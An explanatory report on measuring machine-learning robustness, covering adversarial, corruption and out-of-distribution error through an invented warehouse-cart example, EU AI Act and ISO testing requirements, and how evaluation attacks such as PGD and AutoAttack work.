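# Testing AI systems for robustness and generalisation under distribution shift

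## What the three measures mean

Robustness testing measures how well a trained machine learning system performs on inputs that differ from its training data. An opponent may alter an input on purpose, for instance by sticking tape on a road sign to fool a car's camera. Dirt, noise or bad light may alter it by accident. Or the system may be used in a new setting where the inputs look different even though nobody has altered them. Testers measure performance under each of these conditions separately, and one system can get three very different scores, so anyone who reads that a system "is robust" needs to know which score the writer means. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that much of the literature used "robustness", without a qualifier, to mean only resistance to opponents.

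In an invented example with made-up figures, a camera model signals a warehouse cart to stop or go for every video frame. Its developers trained it on labelled frames from one warehouse, and the operators of a second warehouse now want to use it.

### Loss, error and the two distributions

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (here a frame) and returns an answer $f(x)$. A loss function $\ell$ compares that answer with the correct answer $y$ and returns a number, which is larger for worse answers. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Plain accuracy figures use this loss, so a missed stop and a needless stop count equally, even though a warehouse manager would not consider them equally bad.

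The training distribution $P$ is the population of inputs and correct answers from which the training data came. For the cart, $P$ covers every frame that the cameras in the first warehouse could have recorded, each kind of frame being as common in $P$ as it is on that floor. The target distribution $Q$ is the population that the system will meet in use. The expected error is the average loss over a whole population:

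$$\mathrm{Err}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Err}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}$ means "the average over cases drawn from $P$". Chen and Xia (2026) start from the same pair of formulas in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, but call the training side the "source". Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) point out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that, with the right-or-wrong loss, expected error is the probability of a wrong answer. Accuracy is one minus that probability.

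Nobody can compute either average exactly, since that would take every frame a warehouse could produce. Testers collect labelled cases that the developers did not train on and count the mistakes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares this to estimating the average height of a large population without measuring every person in it. The estimate holds only for the population the sample came from. A thousand new frames from the first warehouse give an estimate of $\mathrm{Err}_P$. A million more would make that estimate very precise but still leave $\mathrm{Err}_Q$ unknown.

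### Two uses of "generalisation error"

The phrase "generalisation error" has two common meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) it means the expected loss on new cases, which is $\mathrm{Err}_P$. In *The Method of Gaps* (2024) it means the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls that difference the generalisation gap and notes that some writers also call it generalisation error.

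A system can have a high error and a gap close to zero. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, which does about as badly on the training cases as on new ones. Someone who reads "generalisation error: 2%" cannot tell whether the system fails on 2% of new cases or fails two percentage points more often on new cases than on training cases.

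Many people calculate the generalisation gap as test error minus training error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that this is only a stand-in for the true gap, which uses the error on the whole population, and that confusing the two can hide the effects of distribution shift, among other things. The sensible rule, followed below, is to use "generalisation gap" for error on new cases minus error on a reference set, and to name that set every time.

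### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift means any difference between $P$ and $Q$. The names for its varieties are used inconsistently, so it is safer to ask what changed than to rely on a name. For example, Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of one variety, covariate shift, and found some that contradict each other, including two in a single paper that are not equivalent.

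In covariate shift, as the term is usually used, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike the photographs the model was trained on.

In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequency of the answers, $P(y)$, changes but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, if a clinic's model predicts diagnoses from symptoms, one disease might become more common while each disease still produces the same symptoms.

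In concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct output changes. The same glass of cola is called a "soda" in one part of the United States and a "pop" in another, so a model that learned the right word in one region gives the wrong word in the other.

Concept shift is the hardest of these. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an extreme version in which the images stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa. Nobody could detect that change from the images alone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes more generally that no learned model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Chen and Xia add a subtler difficulty. Checking whether the relation has changed requires a value of $P(y \mid x)$ under both distributions, and the training distribution fixes no such value for inputs that never occur in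 it. If the second warehouse runs a type of forklift that the first never had, it is undefined whether the right answer for those frames has changed.

In practice, a move tends to mix these kinds of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats the training and test distributions as mixtures of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. A system may encounter domains that were absent from training, or familiar domains in new proportions. A second warehouse is a new domain for the cart, while a busier night shift in the first warehouse changes only the proportions. Because the cart moves, a slippery floor can matter as much as an unfamiliar image. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label "out-of-distribution" does not specify whether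 the change is in what the system observes, in how its surroundings respond, or somewhere else.

### The formulas side by side

| Measure | Error, as a formula | Who chooses the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$ | An opponent, separately for each case, to do the most harm |
| Average error under random alteration | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\ell(f(c(x)),y)\big]$ | Chance, from a list $C$ that the tester wrote beforehand |
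| Out-of-distribution error | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$ | Nobody; the new setting supplies the cases as they are |

The adversarial formula comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which takes the ordinary expected error and puts a maximum inside the average. For each frame $x$, the attacker searches every alteration $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ and picks the one that gives the highest loss. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, which might, for example, limit the change in each pixel's brightness to 3%. A budget needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. With the right-or-wrong loss, a case counts as a failure if even one allowed alteration makes the system get it wrong, as *Probabilistically Robust Learning*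 (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) explains. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of cases the system gets right under every allowed alteration.

The maximum is taken inside the average, and this order matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a formula for adversarial robustness that instead takes the minimum outside, over accuracy on the whole population. Read literally, this means the opponent chooses a single alteration and applies it to every image, which is a weaker attack, so the score can only be equal or higher. Anyone comparing two published figures should check which order was used for each.

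For random alteration, the tester lists a set of changes, such as blur or fog, gives each a weight, and takes the weighted average of the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the average accuracy corruption robustness, and they intend the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. The list doesn't depend on the model under test, so every system faces the same changes. This report uses "perturbation resilience" as the general name for how well performance holds under such changes, and always measures it by correct answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a "perturbation robustness" that counts unchanged answers. A cart that wrongly goes on a clear frame, and goes again when the frame is blurred, would score perfectly on that measure because its answer stayed the same.

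The formula for out-of-distribution error replaces $P$ with $Q$ and contains no alteration. Testers therefore lose the pairing between cases. They can compare a frame before and after blurring, but a frame from the second warehouse has no counterpart in the first.

Random alteration and a new distribution overlap more than the table suggests. Blurring every frame in $P$ produces an artificial distribution $Q$, and the average error under blur is the out-of-distribution error for that $Q$. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, defines its shifted test conditions this way, as a transformation of the original test distribution that leaves the task and the success criterion unchanged. In practice, the two differ in whether $Q$ came from a tester's list or from the place where the system will work.

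### The cart's results

The testers ran the cart's model on 1,000 ordinary frames from the first warehouse, none used in training. They altered the same frames in the worst way they could find within $\varepsilon$. They also altered the original frames with blur, glare and noise, applying each to every frame and weighting the three equally. Then they labelled 400 frames from the second warehouse. The last column gives the gap relative to the 1,000 ordinary frames.

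| Test | Right answers | Accuracy | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 5% | – |
| Worst-case alteration | 520 of 1,000 | 52% | 48% | 43 points |
| Blur, glare and noise | average of three runs | 81% | 19% | 14 points |
| Second warehouse | 328 of 400 | 82% | 18% | 13 points |

The 95% is the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test cases from the training distribution that the system gets right. It covers only the first warehouse. It also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake, so the 50 wrong frames could all be needless stops or all be collisions.

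The 520 frames that survive the worst case must be among the 950 the model normally gets right, because leaving a frame unaltered is one of the allowed alterations. An opponent can therefore break the other 430, or 45% of the 950. The 52% holds only for the chosen $\varepsilon$ and does not predict how the cart will do on an ordinary day with no opponent. It may also be too high. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) explains that a search which misses the worst alteration yields only an upper bound on the true figure, so a better attack might bring 520 down to 300. The figure also does not show how easily each of the 430 frames breaks, since a frame that fails under one alteration in a billion counts the same as one that fails under half of them. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that the worst case can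 give too much weight to regions so small that random alterations would almost never hit them, while random sampling can miss small regions that do matter. Robey and colleagues propose a measure between the two, in which a case fails only when more than a set share of random alterations breaks it.

The 81% is an average, so it could come from 81% on each alteration, or from 90% on blur, 90% on noise and 63% on glare. In the second case, a warehouse with big skylights, where glare makes up half of all disturbances and blur and noise a quarter each, should expect 76.5%. Adding or dropping an alteration could also change the figure. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) notes that no objective criterion decides what goes on such a list, and that a list can give some corruptions too much importance. The 52% is not a lower bound for the 81%. The worst case is never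 better than the average for a single set of alterations, but strong glare changes pixels by far more than a small $\varepsilon$ permits, so the adversarial test doesn't show how low accuracy can fall under glare.

The 82% is the only figure measured in the second warehouse, where the cart is going, and it rests on 400 frames, so chance alone could shift it by a few points. It also can't be used to tell what changed between the warehouses. Suppose the model gets 98% of "go" frames and 83% of "stop" frames right, and a fifth of the frames in the first warehouse call for a stop. Its overall accuracy there is then 95%, matching the reported figure. If half the frames in the second warehouse call for a stop, accuracy drops to 90.5%, even if each kind of frame looks the same as before. About a third of the 13-point gap would then come from the higher share of stop frames, and better cameras would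 not reduce that part. The closeness of the 81% and 82% figures is not evidence that tests with blur, glare and noise can substitute for tests in the new building. Koh and colleagues point to models that withstand image corruptions but still lose accuracy on a different dataset.

The 13-point gap also depends on the reference set. Suppose the model gets 99% of its training frames right. Its accuracy in the second warehouse is 17 points lower than that. Of those 17 points, 4 are lost on fresh frames from the first warehouse and the other 13 with the move to the second. A developer who reports only test error minus training error, both from the first warehouse, would publish a generalisation gap of 4 points.

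## Writing down the claim to be tested

The cart's four scores all came from one model, and each depended on the testers' choices. Readers therefore can't interpret a robustness score until somebody has written down the claim being tested.

Suppose the second warehouse has a roofed loading bay that is open on one side, and the seller promises that the cart "works in bad weather". Nobody can test that promise as it stands, because it sets no limit on the weather or the failure rate and doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure, hitting someone and refusing to move.

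### From "works in bad weather" to a testable claim

The claim should first state the conditions of use, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC call the domain. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), which covers mathematical proof of neural network robustness, requires developers to describe the domain by clearly defined attributes. One of its examples is a face detector for faces that measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and are more than 70% visible. For the cart, the attributes might be rainfall, visibility and lighting. The description should also include the proportions of different cases, since a change in these alone can change a score. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical tests in the same series, gives the example of a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80% male speakers.

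The draft uses "in-domain" to mean within the intended use, which may be wider than the training data. If the developers sell the cart for wet loading bays but trained it only on dry floors, rain is in-domain but outside the training distribution.

Next, the testers list the changes that count, such as drops on the lens, fog, and reflections from a wet floor. ISO's draft requires them to test each change separately whenever possible, and then to test meaningful combinations. They also decide whether an opponent is involved. Rain involves no opponent, so adversarial accuracy is the wrong measure for this claim. If there is an opponent, the testers need a threat model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask for two details that are easy to forget: whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer,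 and whether the defender can adapt after seeing the attack. For example, a saboteur needs a wrong "go" to cause a collision, but a wrong "stop" to hold up deliveries.

The claim should state the size of each change, preferably in units that someone on site can measure, such as millimetres of rain per hour. Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, testers can check whether performance holds up to a given limit (the closed form) or find the largest range over which it holds (the open form). A buyer who knows the local climate needs the closed form, while a developer who doesn't yet know where the cart will go learns more from the open form. For pixel alterations, changing the size limit ε can reverse the ranking of two models, so testers should choose it before they see any results.

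A change can also hide or alter the correct answer. Suppose a person stands eight metres ahead and fog hides them completely. The right answer is still "stop", but nobody could tell that from the frame. Testers could drop such frames, keep the true label, or rule that "stop" is correct whenever a frame is unreadable. Dropping them would inflate the model's score, since these are the frames it is most likely to get wrong, and for a cart the "stop" rule is the safest. Weather can also change the right answer. Braking takes longer on a wet floor, so a pallet far enough away for "go" in the dry may require "stop" in the wet, and a test that rewards unchanged answers would then reward one that could cause a collision. ISO's draft therefore lets developers specify the behaviour they expect. They might require the output to stay the same or change only within a limit, or require the system to detect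 the problem and hand control to an operator.

The claim should also reflect how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 wet frames call for a stop. Model A misses 10 of those stops and makes 90 needless ones, so it gets 90% of frames right. Model B misses 40 and makes 20 needless ones, so it gets 94% right. If one missed stop is as bad as 50 needless stops, A's mistakes are as bad as 590 needless stops and B's are as bad as 2,020. B is the better choice only if a missed stop is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of spam filters already weigh mistakes this way, because losing an important email is worse than letting some spam through. The simplest way to do this in a written claim is to set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

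The claim also needs a point of comparison. One pass rule in ISO's draft limits the drop in performance between ordinary and altered conditions. Used alone, that rule favours weak models. If the permitted drop is two points, a model that falls from 70% to 69% passes, while one that falls from 97% to 94% fails. Also requiring a minimum score prevents weak models from passing this way. A poor score may only mean that the frames were hard, so it also helps to run a named reference model on the same frames, such as the one the warehouse already uses.

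Finally, the draft requires developers to set the pass mark before the assessment. Otherwise someone could see a 4% miss rate and then decide that 5% is acceptable. The pass mark also has to allow for luck. A model that truly misses 1% of stop frames has a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a miss. Allowing one miss in 473 frames gives the same protection but fails fewer good models. A model that truly misses 0.1% would pass 92% of the time under this rule, compared with 74% under the zero-miss rule. Both calculations assume independent frames, so neighbouring frames from one video can't count separately.

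With all of these choices made, "works in bad weather" might become:

> In the loading bay of the second warehouse, by day or under lamps, the model misses fewer than 1% of the frames that require a stop and stops needlessly on fewer than 10% of the others. Both limits hold in each of three conditions: rain of up to 10 mm an hour, fog with at least 20 metres of visibility, and the two together. A person who knows the cart's braking distance on a wet floor decides the correct answer for each frame, and any unreadable frame counts as "stop". The model passes if, in each condition, it misses at most 1 of 473 stop frames from separate runs, stops needlessly on at most 80 of 1,000 other frames from separate runs, and misses no more stops than the current model does on the same frames.

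This wording requires frames from the second warehouse in real rain and fog, so the result is an out-of-distribution error. If the testers instead add artificial rain to dry-weather frames from the first warehouse, they measure perturbation resilience, which supports a different claim.

### The dispute over small pixel-level alterations

Much of the research on adversarial attacks follows the same rules as the cart's worst-case test, with an ε often so small that a person would hardly notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example.

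Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or re-film a television screen because viewers will put up with it. Spammers compose images from scratch, so there is no original to resemble. In the best-known motivating example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. The usual ways of measuring ε also match human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large change for most images.

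Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The best defence at the time came from Mądry and colleagues, and nobody had broken it within its own limit on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed only six queries to cause an error. This is one defence on one simple dataset, but it shows that a model can score well against small pixel changes and still fail on other changes that leave the correct answer the same.

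An attacker can also change nothing and wait for an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier.

The same paper includes part of the case for the standard rules. Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors and an early researcher on such attacks, dissented on some points. He and two colleagues had adopted the small-change rules as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If ε is small enough, the correct label stays the same after the image is altered, so a computer can score millions of alterations without asking a person. The rules are also precise enough for different laboratories to compare results. Although the definition is exact, finding the worst alteration is computationally intractable in general, and by 2018 later work had shown that 18 proposed defences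 were weaker than first reported.

Goodfellow also argued that such errors reveal a real weakness. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Random testing might never hit an input that an attacker can calculate in one step. He thought developers should estimate how often attacks will happen, because it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

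The cart shows how that estimate works. The present model scores 95% on ordinary frames and 52% under attack. Suppose a hardened version scores 91% and 75%. If a share $q$ of frames comes under attack, the two are equally accurate when

$$95-43q = 91-16q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.15$. The hardened version is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of frames. If an error on an attacked frame does ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the break-even share falls to about 1.7%.

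The critics have the better case on security. A small-ε score can't support a claim that a system is safe from attackers unless the threat model gives a reason why they would keep to small changes. In the warehouse, altering individual pixels would mean breaking into the link between camera and model, and someone who could do that might be able to send a false "go" directly. Tape on signs and printed clothing are more plausible attacks, so a security test of the cart should use them. Small-ε tests are still useful for comparing training methods and finding weaknesses that random alterations miss. They also suit mathematical proof, which needs an exactly defined set of alterations.

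### What the law and the standards require

The EU AI Act sets testing duties for "high-risk" systems, including some biometric systems and other uses listed in Annex III, and certain safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figures. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed, must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Their systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which is the article's closest match to perturbation resilience. Providers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article doesn't explicitly require them to measure out-of-distribution error, though they would struggle to show consistent performance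 over a system's life without doing so.

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers to test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers are therefore legally required to set a threshold in advance, but they choose its value and must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also moved machinery, which would include the cart, out of the group of products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. If a high-risk system meets the relevant conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, the amended Act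 also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including the measures against adversarial examples.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes methods in more detail. The first part (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing techniques. The second part, ISO's standard on mathematical proof, covers deliberate and natural changes within a bounded domain. For instance, a developer might try to prove that a system still labels a photograph of a car as "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The attempt ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof would hold only for that photograph and would not measure error in a new setting.

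The draft third part covers all three measures but lets developers choose which to assess. They must document that choice and justify their thresholds, for which the draft gives no values. In mid-2026 ISO's catalogue still listed the draft as under development, with voting closed.

European bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, a system that follows one of these standards gains a legal presumption of conformity once the standard is published in the EU's Official Journal. DIN, Germany's standards body, gives 4 August 2026 on its project page as the start date for the robustness part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. For now, providers have to choose their own figures and be ready to defend them.

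## Measuring accuracy under deliberate attack

When a claim involves an opponent, testers look for the worst alteration the threat model allows to each test case, then count the cases the system still gets right. They can calculate that alteration for a very simple model, but for a deep neural network they have to search for it and may miss it. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore only an upper limit on true adversarial accuracy, which for the cart is at most 52%.

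### A model simple enough for a formula

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies its three inputs by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, adds the results, and answers "stop" if the total is above zero and "go" if it is below. For a case it classifies correctly, the margin $m$ is the distance between the total and zero.

An attacker may change each input by at most ε. To turn a correct "stop" into a "go", the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by ε and raises the second by ε, because its weight is negative. The total then falls by

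$$\varepsilon\,(|1|+|-2|+|0.5|)=3.5\,\varepsilon .$$

No other allowed change lowers it further, so the answer flips once ε exceeds $m/3.5$. A correct "go" flips at the same ε, with the opposite changes.

Take four cases that the model gets right, with margins of 0.14, 0.30, 0.70 and 1.05. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can take 0.35 off each margin. This flips the first two cases but not the other two, so adversarial accuracy is 50%.

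Random changes of the same size would seldom reveal the weakness in the 0.30 case. If each input moves by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the answer flips about once in 384 tries. Failures can be far rarer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion.

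The result also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The example used the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of inputs changed. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives a general formula for a linear boundary. The formula divides the margin by a measure of the weights that depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ that measure is the sum of the weights' sizes (3.5), for ℓ2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares (about 2.29), and for ℓ1 it is the size of the largest weight (2).

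| Margin | Flips beyond, ℓ∞ | Flips beyond, ℓ2 | Flips beyond, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| 0.30 | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.150 |
| 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.306 | 0.350 |
| 1.05 | 0.300 | 0.458 | 0.525 |

At ε = 0.1, the same model has 50% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 75% under ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, so ε is uninformative unless the norm is also given.

The more inputs a model has, the less each one needs to change to alter the output. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights of a linear model average 0.5 in size, changing every input by 0.01 can move the output by about 15. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks behave enough like linear models to share this weakness. It tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss.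 One network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Searching with gradients

In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on all the others, so the linear formula is only an approximation near a given image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) notes that calculating adversarial accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact methods exist for some networks but are too slow for large ones.

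The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient, a list with one number per input that gives how fast the loss would rise if that input rose slightly. For a limit on each pixel, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient. This costs two queries.
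3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check whether the answer turns wrong.
6. Start again from other random points. The case counts as broken if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues write steps 2 to 4 as one formula, in which $\Pi$ is the projection and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient:

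$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

On the linear model with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the 0.30 margin falls to 0.16 after one step and 0.02 after two. A third step would move each input 0.12 from its starting value, but the projection limits the change to 0.1, which leaves a margin of −0.05 and a wrong answer. The 0.70 margin falls to 0.35 after three steps, and further steps don't reduce it.

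On a linear model, PGD finds the true worst case. On a network, it can get stuck at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though a worse alteration exists elsewhere within ε. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far from each other, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand every attack that relies only on gradients.

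Later tests showed that this depends heavily on how testers set up the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two main causes of failure. The first is a fixed step size. The best size differs from model to model, and with a fixed one the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a paper that reports "1,000 steps of PGD" may describe a weak attack. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Developers can cause this by accident, since multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large number makes it look far more confident without changing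 its answers.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

AutoAttack begins by running Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at fixed points (steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a run of 100). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, and it beat the best of the six on 32 of them.

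The next part keeps this search but replaces the loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the model's raw output scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the right answer and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Suppose the right answer scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4. The DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 still gives −0.5, so high confidence no longer stops the attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong answers. One of the models on which the DLR loss made the largest difference was a defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and it still scored 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% with the DLR loss.

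The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, rather than the most harmful change within ε. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the nearest point where the classification would change, and moves there with a bias towards the original image. Whenever the model misclassifies the result, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. It needs no step size, and rescaling the model's scores doesn't affect it. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB reduced accuracy to 31.19%, compared with 33.61% for the DLR attack. The four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%, because they fooled the model on different images.

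The last attack in AutoAttack is Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which uses only the model's output scores and so still works when the gradients are zero. It covers the image with random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a square patch at a random position and shifts each colour channel in it up or down by the full ε. It keeps a change if the correct class's score falls relative to the others, and the squares shrink as the search goes on. It is the only one of the four attacks that a buyer can run without access to the model's weights.

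Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as correct only if it survives all four. One defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28% shows why a mixture helps. FAB broke no images, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together the four reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that the defence's developers had reported.

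Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published work on defences. On 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on 8. On the remaining model, the accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and the developers had used an attack that took much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. So AutoAttack can miss alterations that a longer search finds.

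RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The ranking sets ε at 8/255 for the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, about 3% of the brightness range. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, it lists that lower accuracy too. It excludes models that have zero gradients, give random answers or run a search before answering, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. A good score on an eligible model still needs checking before anyone relies on it.

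Some testers save time by running only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5% above the RobustBench figures. The shortened test may be acceptable for comparing models that all take it, but not for comparing one of them with a model on the public RobustBench ranking.

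The cart's operators could not use AutoAttack unchanged, because their model has only two answers, "stop" and "go". AutoAttack's DLR formula needs a third-highest score, and the targeted version also uses a fourth. The operators would have to replace the formula, for example with the plain difference between the two scores. That difference depends on the scale of the scores, so they should also run FAB, which is unaffected by scale.

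### Finding the smallest alteration that works

A test at one ε gives one number. Minimum-norm attacks, the family to which FAB belongs, look for the smallest alteration that changes each answer, and their results give the accuracy at every ε. If $d(x_i)$ is the size of the smallest successful alteration for case $i$, and $d=0$ for cases the model already gets wrong, then accuracy at budget ε is

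$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big],$$

the share of cases that need a change larger than ε. For the four linear cases under ℓ∞, the curve stays at 100% until ε reaches 0.04, then drops to 75%, to 50% at 0.086, to 25% at 0.20 and to zero at 0.30. At ε = 0 the curve gives the clean accuracy.

In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) sort gradient-based minimum-norm attacks into three families. Soft-constraint attacks combine the size of the change and the model's error into one quantity, with a weight that testers have to tune for each image. Boundary attacks such as FAB move along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image, and each step takes a fair amount of computation. The third family runs PGD while adjusting ε.

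Pintor and colleagues' attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), belongs to this last family. It estimates the distance to a wrong answer with the linear formula, using the local gradient in place of fixed weights, and sets ε to that distance. It then takes a PGD step within ε. It keeps updating the estimate until an alteration produces a wrong answer. After that, it shrinks ε by a small percentage each time the answer is wrong and enlarges it slightly each time the answer is right again. These adjustments become smaller over time, so the image settles close to the point where the answer changes.

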